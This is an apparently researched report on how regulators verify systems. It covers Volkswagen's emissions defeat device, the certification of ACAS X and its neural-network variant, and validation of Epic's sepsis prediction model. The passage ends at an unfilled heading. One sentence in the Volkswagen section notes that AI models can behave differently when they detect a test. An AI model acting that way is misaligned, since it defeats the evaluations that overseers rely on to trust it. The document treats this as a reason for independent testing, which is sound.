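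Volkswagen's software compared the car's speed, engine running time, air pressure and steering wheel position with the values typical of an emissions test. In a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn for many minutes while nobody steers. If the readings matched, the software used a calibration that kept nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, within the limit. Otherwise it switched to a second calibration that cleaned the exhaust much less. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) reports that Volkswagen told the agencies that all three generations of the engine had a separate calibration for certification tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

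To clean the exhaust fully, some of the cars stored nitrogen oxides in a trap, which the engine had to clear regularly by burning extra fuel. Others sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that the owner had to keep filled. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who later measured the cars, describes the diesel designer's problem as meeting the emission limits while keeping down engine cost, running cost and warranty claims. The second calibration let Volkswagen avoid that trade-off.

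### The West Virginia road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to study how European diesel cars sold in the United States performed on the road. The engineers had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. They were not looking for cheating, and Thiruvengadam, one of the engineers, says that serendipity played a major role in what followed.

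Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the emissions of three cars on the road, using portable equipment that sampled the exhaust. The five routes covered a motorway, a mountain road and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. One car also travelled nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The report calls the cars A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two with the worst results were Volkswagens. They were a Jetta and a Passat, and the third car was a BMW X5.

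The limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Exhaust treatment | Official test cycle in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta (A) | Trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat (B) | Urea | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 (C) | Urea | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

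The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with a warm engine, while the official test includes a cold start, when a car normally emits more. This difference should have lowered the road results relative to the laboratory ones.

Thompson and colleagues considered innocent explanations. They had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. The Jetta emitted 19% to 90% more nitrogen oxides while it was burning soot out of its particle filter, possibly because this stopped the trap from clearing itself, but even a 90% increase could not account for a factor of 15. The Passat averaged six times the limit on the long journey, yet it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

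The report made no accusations and limited its conclusions to the three cars. This was reasonable, since the BMW's result on the mountain road shows that a car can exceed the limit on a hard climb without any software that recognises a test. But the size of the gap and its presence in ordinary driving needed explaining.

### From the measurements to the admission

The regulators learned of the measurements because the California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions authority, had tested two of the cars in its laboratory for the study. In May 2014 the board and the EPA began asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem.

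In May 2015 the board tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. It also devised a laboratory cycle that repeated the middle part of the official schedule, and nitrogen oxide emissions kept rising as the cycle ran. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

The agencies then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. This threat led the company to admit on 3 September 2015, after more than a year of denials, that it had installed a defeat device. The EPA published its notice of violation on 18 September.

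When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its engineers had meanwhile improved the software. Some cars had been staying in test mode on the road, which the engineers suspected was damaging parts of the exhaust system. They added the steering wheel check to help the software better distinguish tests from normal driving, and installed it in customers' cars through updates that the company presented as improvements.

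After the admission, in October 2015, the head of Volkswagen's American business, Michael Horn, told Congress that the company was withdrawing its EPA application for the 2016 models. *Volkswagen's Withdrawal of EPA Application Is Not Because of 'Defeat Device'* (Stevenson, 2015) reports that Horn said those cars had another software feature that the company should have disclosed.

### Penalties and later cases

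A certificate covers only cars that match the carmaker's description of them. The EPA could therefore treat every car with undeclared software as a car sold without a certificate, for which the maximum penalty was $37,500:

$$482{,}000 \times \$37{,}500 \approx \$18 \ \text{billion}$$

Volkswagen settled for less than the maximum penalty, but in June 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts sent two employees to prison, James Liang for 40 months and Oliver Schmidt for seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

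Later cases show that the duty to declare helps a regulator even when a company has ignored it. West Virginia engineers also tested Fiat Chrysler diesels. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes road and laboratory tests of five Jeeps and Ram pickups. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary emission control devices in about 104,000 vehicles. The agency had not yet decided whether any of them were defeat devices, and it did not need to, because proving that software is missing from a list is much easier than proving what its designers intended. Fiat Chrysler denied that it had intended to cheat, but settled the civil claims in 2019 for about $800 million, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2022.

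Daimler agreed to pay $1.5 billion in 2020 over cars and vans with at least 16 undeclared AECDs. The engine maker Cummins accepted a civil penalty of $1.675 billion in 2023. The government alleged that 630,000 pickup engines had defeat devices and that another 330,000 had undeclared AECDs.

These cases suggest that the duty did not deter other companies before 2015. They are weaker evidence about deterrence since then, because investigators took years to uncover most of the software, and carmakers had designed much of it before Volkswagen was penalized. But some of the undeclared Cummins software was in engines for model years up to 2023.

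### Tests a carmaker cannot predict

Carmakers already had a duty to borrow cars from customers and check that they still met the emission limits. But the rules call for at most a handful of cars from each group and prescribe standard laboratory cycles, so a car with software that detected the certification test would pass these checks too. Boeing's fuselage tests before Aloha Airlines Flight 243 had a similar but unintended weakness.

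Independent testing was not enough either. California's own laboratory ran the official cycle on the Jetta and the Passat, and both passed comfortably. It found the excess emissions only after it changed the cycle. An emissions declaration is therefore reliable only to the extent that someone other than the developer has checked it with a test the developer could not predict. The same applies to any system that can detect a test, including AI models that behave differently when they do.

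The EPA already had the power to test any car in conditions drivers normally meet. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, it wrote to all carmakers that it would run additional tests for defeat devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports. Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's vehicle office, told reporters that manufacturers did not need to know what the tests would be.

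The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility thought this inadequate, and complained in *How EPA Facilitates Auto Emission Fraud* that the agency still relied on roller tests and neglected the road data it collected. The complaint about road data has force, but California's repeated test cycle shows that a laboratory can also catch a cheat if it varies the test. Road measurements are also hard to repeat. On the Passat's long journey, emissions averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

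American rules also identify some defeat devices purely from behaviour. For carbon monoxide, the EPA draws a straight line between the limit for cold tests, $L_{25}$, which applies up to 25 °F, and the limit at 68 °F, $L_{68}$. The guideline at a temperature $T$ between them is

$$G(T) = L_{25} + \frac{T-25}{68-25}\,(L_{68}-L_{25})$$

If the limits were 10 grams per mile at the colder temperature and 4 at the warmer one, the guideline halfway between the two temperatures would be 7. A car that emitted 8 there would be open to investigation. If it emitted 11, more than the cold limit, the EPA would automatically treat it as having a defeat device, without having to examine the code or the designer's motives.

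The EU had banned defeat devices for years without requiring carmakers to list their emission strategies in detail. Since 2016, carmakers have had to give the approval authority a confidential "extended documentation package". It describes the normal strategy, every auxiliary strategy that departs from it, and the conditions in which each operates. Later amendments added software versions and a technical justification for each auxiliary strategy. A carmaker that claims a strategy protects the engine must show what damage would occur without it.

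From September 2017 the EU also required new types of car to pass a test on public roads. It initially let them emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, so a diesel with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168. It later reduced the multiple to 1.1. The route and traffic vary, but the rules restrict temperature, altitude and the mix of driving, and a carmaker can still design cars around those restrictions. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test cars already on sale, and the European Commission can run its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

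An emission strategy can be unlawful even if an authority has approved it. Many diesels reduce exhaust cleaning when temperatures fall outside a set range. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Volkswagen software that allowed full cleaning only between 15 and 33 °C, although the German authority had approved it. The court held that protecting the engine cannot justify a strategy that would reduce cleaning for most of the year. In August 2025 it added that a carmaker cannot use the authority's approval to avoid compensating buyers.

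In the United States, Toyota's truck subsidiary Hino agreed in January 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $1.6 billion after its engineers altered or invented emission test results for years. The EPA amended its vehicle rules in February 2026, but the version in force in July 2026 still requires carmakers to list and justify every auxiliary emission control device (AECD). For heavy-duty engines, federal regulations require manufacturers to treat devices that activate differently as separate AECDs, which makes it harder to hide one function inside the description of another.

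New types of car must comply with Euro 7, the EU's next emission standard, from 29 November 2026. The standard requires cars to monitor their emissions throughout their working lives. The manufacturer supplies the monitoring software, so authorities will still need their own measurements to check it.

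## How aviation approved a collision-avoidance logic that was computed and not written

A computer calculated the rules that ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses to choose an instruction for the pilot. It worked from a model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties that people had chosen. The developers had nothing to hide, but they had not written the rules themselves, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what their hidden software did and why they had written it. The FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization still accepted ACAS X, based on evidence of how it performs.

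ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "do not descend". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the core logic of TCAS. The system extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close, it calculates what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, then the mildest advisory in that direction that leaves enough. Engineers wrote many more rules around this core to handle sensor errors and several intruders at once.

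TCAS was hard to understand even though its rules were written down. According to Katz and colleagues, any change to a rule could affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. TCAS also alerted too often, and more than 80% of its advisories in the United States came during normal operations. In 2009 the FAA and Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, began formal research on a replacement.

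### From a model and a list of costs to a table

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain the method. It treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices whose results are uncertain. The designers have to specify four things:

- **States.** In the version for airliners, five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the advisory already showing, and the time until the two are too close horizontally. Dividing each quantity into steps gives as many as 10 million combinations.
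- **Actions.** These are the advisories, which are the same as those of TCAS, and the option of giving none.
- **Transition probabilities.** For every state and action, the model gives the chance of each possible next state. The intruder may speed up or slow down vertically at random, and the pilot may respond sooner or later.
- **Costs.** A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a very large cost. Alerting the pilot, strengthening an advisory and reversing one have small costs.

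A technique called dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in every state. If $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next, the expected total cost is

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it knows the costs, and works backwards one step at a time.

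A toy example shows how the computation produces an advisory. Suppose altitude is divided into blocks, and the aircraft collide if they are in the same block when time runs out. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 40. Without an advisory, the gap between the aircraft stays the same with probability 0.4 and shifts one block up or down with probability 0.3 each. After "climb", the pilot's aircraft rises one block with probability 0.9, and otherwise the gap stays the same. "Descend" works the same way in the opposite direction.

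| Steps left | Position of the pilot's aircraft | Expected cost of no advisory | Expected cost of the best advisory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same block as the intruder | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 | 40 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 140 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | One block above | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 40 | Climb |
| 1 | One block below | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 40 | Descend |
| 2 | Same block as the intruder | 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 40 = 80 | 40 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 140 = 90 | No advisory yet |

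When the aircraft are at the same altitude with two steps left, waiting has the lowest expected penalty, because an advisory one step later will usually work. Nobody wrote a rule to wait; the choice was computed from the penalties. If the designers lowered the penalty for an advisory from 40 to 20, the expected penalty would be 60 for waiting and 50 for climbing, so the new table would tell the pilot to climb at once.

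The real calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Once a second during flight, ACAS X estimates which states the aircraft may be in, averages the table's figures over those states, and shows the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

People chose the variables, the advisories, the form of the probability models and every cost. They also wrote some adjustments that ACAS X applies in flight, such as a penalty on descending near the ground. The optimiser filled in the table that determines when an advisory appears and in which direction. Anyone who has the model and the costs can recompute an entry in the table and see which of them produced it, which is not possible with the parameters of a trained neural network. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, nevertheless calls this method machine learning.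 ACAS X has a design rationale for its objectives and assumptions, but not for its individual advisories.

### Correcting behaviour that nobody had planned

The first tables in the main tuning effort reversed their advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, Holland and colleagues found ten reversals in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which amounts to a written rule against it. They went through nine versions in fifteen months. Each time, experts examined the results, decided what was wrong and changed the penalties, and the computer then produced a new table.

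Some unplanned behaviour turned out to be sensible. When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the choices of a simplified version of the logic, they found a small notch where the system delayed its advisory even though the aircraft were at almost the same altitude. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. At that point it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up above the other, so an early advisory may be unnecessary or point the wrong way.

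The same plots showed no advisories in the last five seconds, because the simplified model assumed that every pilot took exactly five seconds to respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a logic optimised for one fixed response can become less safe when pilots respond differently. The developers gave the full model a range of delays. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots and MCAS but kept the details in an internal analysis. In ACAS X the assumption is an input to the calculation, so a reviewer can change it and see which advisories change.

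The team could also leave something out of the model by mistake or for convenience. The 2012 version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The team had not modelled these approaches explicitly, because they carry little risk unless somebody makes an error. The developers found the problem by testing parallel approaches separately, and later computed a dedicated table for them.

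### Simulations, flights and proofs

The main evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory used nine months of American radar data to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other, and generated millions of encounters from it. They measured safety by the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

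Holland and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near-collisions that would not have happened without its advice. TCAS caused twice as many such near-collisions. In simulations of more than 100,000 encounters recorded in real traffic, ACAS X also issued at most half as many advisories as TCAS.

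These figures come from the developers and describe an early version. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compares a later version with TCAS in European traffic. EUROCONTROL built its model from over 12 million flight hours of radar data, then simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It found that ACAS X improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. The number of advisories fell by about 60%.

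The two sets of results agree on the reduction in advisories, but the European safety gain is much smaller when pilots comply. The organisations used different encounters and versions of the logic, so the figures are not directly comparable. They still show how much a claim such as "this system is 59% safer" depends on the encounters chosen for the test.

EUROCONTROL also found conditions in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was more effective when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. ACAS X issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the cases without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from these cases.

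Simulation can miss problems that appear only in an aircraft or with a real crew. The team flew 279 scripted encounters in two rounds of developmental flight tests and used the results to correct the simulation tools and several performance faults, as Katz and colleagues describe. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and how it tracked other aircraft. These flights were far too few to measure collision risk, and engineers did not use them for that.

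Random simulation also finds rare failures slowly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a program that learns, by trial and error, which sequences of events are most likely to end in a near-collision. Researchers used it on prototypes of ACAS X, so the designers could examine the worst plausible cases during development.

Other researchers tried to prove that the advisories were safe. Jeannin and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out the positions and speeds from which a given advisory would keep two aircraft apart, and checked the proof with a computer. They then compared these conditions with the table and found encounters in which ACAS X gave an advisory that did not meet them. Some of these advisories may not have been faults. The proof assumed a particular pilot response and, in its simplest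 form, a single advisory, whereas ACAS X can correct itself with a second. Its designers also accepted some risk in exchange for fewer alerts. But the comparison gave the developers specific encounters to examine, including combinations that a random simulation might have missed.

These proofs also depended on the intruder flying predictably. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre against the pilot's aircraft. A proof of this kind covers more encounters, but it applies to a mathematical model of the system, so somebody still has to check that the table, the interpolation between its entries and the extra rules applied in flight behave as the model does.

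### What certifiers and pilots received

RTCA, the American body that writes technical standards for aviation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. RTCA develops such standards with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, on committees that include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The developers of ACAS X regularly presented their safety and alerting results to these committees, and outside organisations ran their own evaluations.

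The resulting standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, sets out the system's goals, operating conditions, required performance and tests. It also includes the logic as code in the programming language Julia. Manufacturers implement the code and load the table, and the FAA approves their equipment against TSO-C219, an order that refers to the standard. *NPA 2023-04* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace. EASA later issued an opinion in favour of letting airlines use either TCAS or ACAS Xa.

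Certifiers therefore had the objectives, the assumptions, the complete logic and extensive test evidence, but no document that gave a reason for each advisory. They could still ask for the reasons behind the measures used to judge the logic. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), which summarises the European validation work, describes performance indicators, each with a rationale and a threshold for acceptable results. An engineer could learn from it why reversals are undesirable and how many are too many, but not why the table recommends one in a particular encounter.

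The FAA also had an unusual advantage. It had funded the development of ACAS X and led the programme, so it did not have to rely on a manufacturer to volunteer information, as it had to with MCAS. A certifier that receives a finished system from a company would need a disclosure duty to obtain the model, the cost function and the failed versions. Under section 105 of the aircraft certification act, it would receive failure modes and a safety assessment, but the section has no category for such development records.

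Pilots received much less information, and probably needed less, because ACAS Xa uses the same advisories as TCAS and the same procedures for following them. Authorities also publish booklets about how the system works and its limits. EUROCONTROL recommended that training material tell pilots that some very close encounters will not produce an advisory, and that a timely traffic alert does not always come before an advisory. A pilot who knows this is less likely to mistake silence for a broken unit, or to wait for an alert that may not come.

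Disclosure continues after the system enters service. Each time TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it broadcasts a report, which ground stations can record. Regulators, airlines and research organisations study these reports for unexpected behaviour. EUROCONTROL asked for such monitoring of ACAS Xa because future traffic might involve risks absent from the simulated encounters.

### Why ordinary software approval relies on traceability

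Most aircraft software goes through a different process. DO-178C, a standard that RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for developing and checking airborne software. The objectives are stricter when a failure would have more serious consequences. One of the standard's central ideas is traceability, a documented link in both directions between each requirement and the design element that meets it. For critical software, a developer must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line of code back to its requirement.

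The backward link helps guard against hidden features. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and record which code runs. If some code never runs, they have to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, the code may be left over and have to be removed, or it may be meant for another configuration, in which case they must show that it cannot run by accident. The aim is to leave no code that serves a purpose nobody asked for, even if it would never cause a test to fail.

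None of the clinic's requirements would explain why the first version of the fridge alarm had a line that ignores sudden jumps, so a reviewer would have had to ask the engineers.

ACAS X can formally pass such a review. The code that looks up the table is short, and an engineer can trace it to the standard. DO-178C also has a category for data that changes how software behaves without being code, and developers have to verify such data separately. But the table traces only to a requirement to use this table, so the trace can show that a manufacturer has loaded the right numbers but not whether the numbers are good. The simulations, flight tests and proofs had to show that the numbers were good before RTCA put the table into the standard.

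### The neural-network version of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven variables in its horizontal logic: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are too close vertically, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. With seven variables, the table is very large. An early version took up more than two gigabytes, and the computers on many aircraft have little memory.

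Researchers at Stanford University therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time variable. Each network took the other five variables as input and gave a score for each advisory. Each had six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 adjustable parameters, and the 45 together took up less than three megabytes. The networks remained a research prototype, and other ways of shrinking the table, such as the decision diagrams in the 2026 paper, were still under study.

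Replacing the table with a network removes the link between requirements and code that DO-178C relies on. An engineer can recompute any entry in the table, but no parameter in the network corresponds to an encounter or a requirement, since each one contributes to the scores for a wide range of inputs. Checking for unused code does not help either, because a few tests will activate nearly every unit in the network and the record of what ran will look complete without revealing unintended behaviour. The network can also score a different advisory highest from the one the table would select in some states, and its developer has no line of code to inspect for the reason.

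One answer is to prove properties of the network directly, and in 2017 a team at Stanford published a tool for this called Reluplex. Each unit in these networks either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once the units doing each are specified, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and a tool can calculate whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to try, so Reluplex separates the two cases for a unit only when the calculation requires it.

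The team proved, for example, that the networks they checked would never report "clear of conflict" for any input in a stated range where the intruder was straight ahead and coming closer. The tool ran out of time on some other properties. It also found a counterexample to the expectation that, after advising a weak left turn and with plenty of vertical distance, one network would either keep advising the turn or report "clear of conflict". A proof can give a guarantee for every input in a range, which no test suite can do. But a person has to think of the property first, and a proof about the network's mathematics may not hold if the aircraft's computer rounds numbers differently.

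The ACAS Xu networks are also unusually easy to check because they are tiny, have only five inputs, and can be compared with the original table, which gives the right answer at every point on its grid. Someone who trains a network to recognise a runway in camera images has no such table.

### Standards for machine learning in 2026

Aviation's standards bodies concluded early on that they could not simply apply the existing standards to systems that contain machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a report by the engineering standards organisation SAE International, analyses why those standards are not reliable for such systems and what a new one would have to cover.

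EASA proposes to replace part of the traceability chain with learning assurance, which it has been developing since 2020. The developer first defines the conditions in which the model will operate, then shows that its data represent those conditions and records where the data came from. It documents the training process, keeps separate data for testing, and estimates how much worse the model might perform on new inputs. It must also check that small changes in the input do not produce large errors, and that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one it trained. The documentation links requirements to data and data to a tested model, whereas in ordinary software it would link requirements to lines of code.

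EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a focus on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. On its page for the proposal, EASA presents the specifications as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are generic. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

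The industry standard is also unfinished. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a document, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324, that gives guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. In August 2025, the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed it as under development.

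*WG-114*, the EUROCAE page for the working group responsible, lists a further report on reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027, that will examine what the new standard lacks for systems that use it. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, which makes it the kind of machine learning closest to the method behind ACAS X.

The FAA has set out a direction but no detailed method. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), it distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. It proposes starting with low-risk uses to gain experience and relying on industry standards where possible. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because that could obscure who is responsible for it. The roadmap imposes no requirements on developers.

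### Whether the replacements are equivalent

Supporters of the new methods can point out that traceability has never shown that a requirement is right. MCAS moved the stabiliser as Boeing's requirements specified, and the fault was in their assumptions about sensors and pilots. Engineers also could not predict the effect of a small change to TCAS from its written rules. They had to run large simulations for TCAS as well, so ACAS X lost little in practice by giving up a rule-by-rule rationale. It gained explicit assumptions, and a measured risk ratio is a better measure of the danger to passengers than a complete set of links between documents.

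Traceability's main strength is finding functions that nobody requested. A reviewer can notice an unexplained line of code without knowing which conditions would trigger it. Learning assurance has no close substitute for this. It can require data from every part of the intended operating conditions, but people decide which conditions to list, and they can overlook one, as the developers of ACAS X did with parallel runways. If the test set has the same omission as the training data, testing will not reveal the gap. Proofs over whole ranges of inputs help, but so far mostly with small networks and with properties that somebody has thought to specify.

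Airlines have flown for decades with software approved under DO-178C and its predecessors, but the machine-learning standards have no comparable record in service, and the main one is still a draft. ACAS X does not provide such a record, because its table is the exact solution to a problem that people had written down, and its developers could recompute any entry they doubted.

On this evidence, the new methods are nearly as good as the old ones at showing that a system performs well in known conditions, and may be better. They are weaker at ruling out hidden features. A certifier could accept that weakness in an advisory system like ACAS X, because a pilot acts on its advice, it issues a limited set of instructions, and it can be compared with its predecessor. If a neural network controlled an aircraft directly, the certifier would need some other protection, such as a simple, conventionally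 written monitor that takes over when the network's output leaves a safe range.

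## Telling clinicians how prediction software works

Epic Systems, an American company, built into its hospital record software a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the program. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

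Regulators, airlines and pilots' unions followed the testing of ACAS X for years before anyone relied on it. Hospitals that switched on the Epic sepsis model, by contrast, mostly had Epic's own account of how well it worked. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

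### The model and the test at Michigan

The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n)}}$$

Here the $x$ values are facts such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A computer calculated the weights $w$ to fit about 405,000 past patient encounters at three health systems, and every hospital received the same weights. The formula is far simpler than a neural network, and anyone with the list of weights can work out which facts raised a patient's score. But a hospital can't tell from the list whether the formula will work on its own patients.

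In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They compared its scores with actual sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

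Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, about two thirds:

$$\frac{843}{2{,}552} \approx 33\% \ \text{of cases caught} \qquad \frac{843}{6{,}971} \approx 12\% \ \text{of alerts correct}$$

Staff would therefore have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In most of the cases the model caught, all but 183, doctors had already given antibiotics in good time, so the alert would have added little. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, adds that the model was poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks did not match how often sepsis occurred.

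Epic disputed the conclusion, saying that each hospital has to choose a suitable alert threshold and that its customers could already see the formula and the accuracy figures. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The reply about access means that Epic had disclosed a good deal to its customers, but they still lacked a result from a hospital that had not helped to build the model.

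The two sets of figures also use different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied largely on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A hospital that saw "AUC 0.83" without the definition could not know what the model was good at predicting.

### Later tests and the revised model

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC in external validations at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

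Some of the variation comes from which scores researchers count. In a second Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and drugs, which appear in the record and raise the score. The model then looks accurate because its scores reflect what doctors already suspect.

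Performance can also change when the patients do. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied the weeks around the arrival of COVID-19. Total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Although nobody had altered the software, a disclosure that Epic had written accurately in 2019 would have misled a nurse in April 2020.

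Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and trains on the records of the hospital that will use it. The multicentre validation covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than Michigan's figure for the first version. The study also found large differences between institutions, many false alarms and a heavy alert burden, and recommended that hospitals validate the model locally.

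Local training makes disclosure harder in one respect. The first version used a single formula that Epic could describe, but with the second, each hospital has its own model, and nobody can report how well it performs until someone has trained and tested it there.

### The source attributes required by HTI-1

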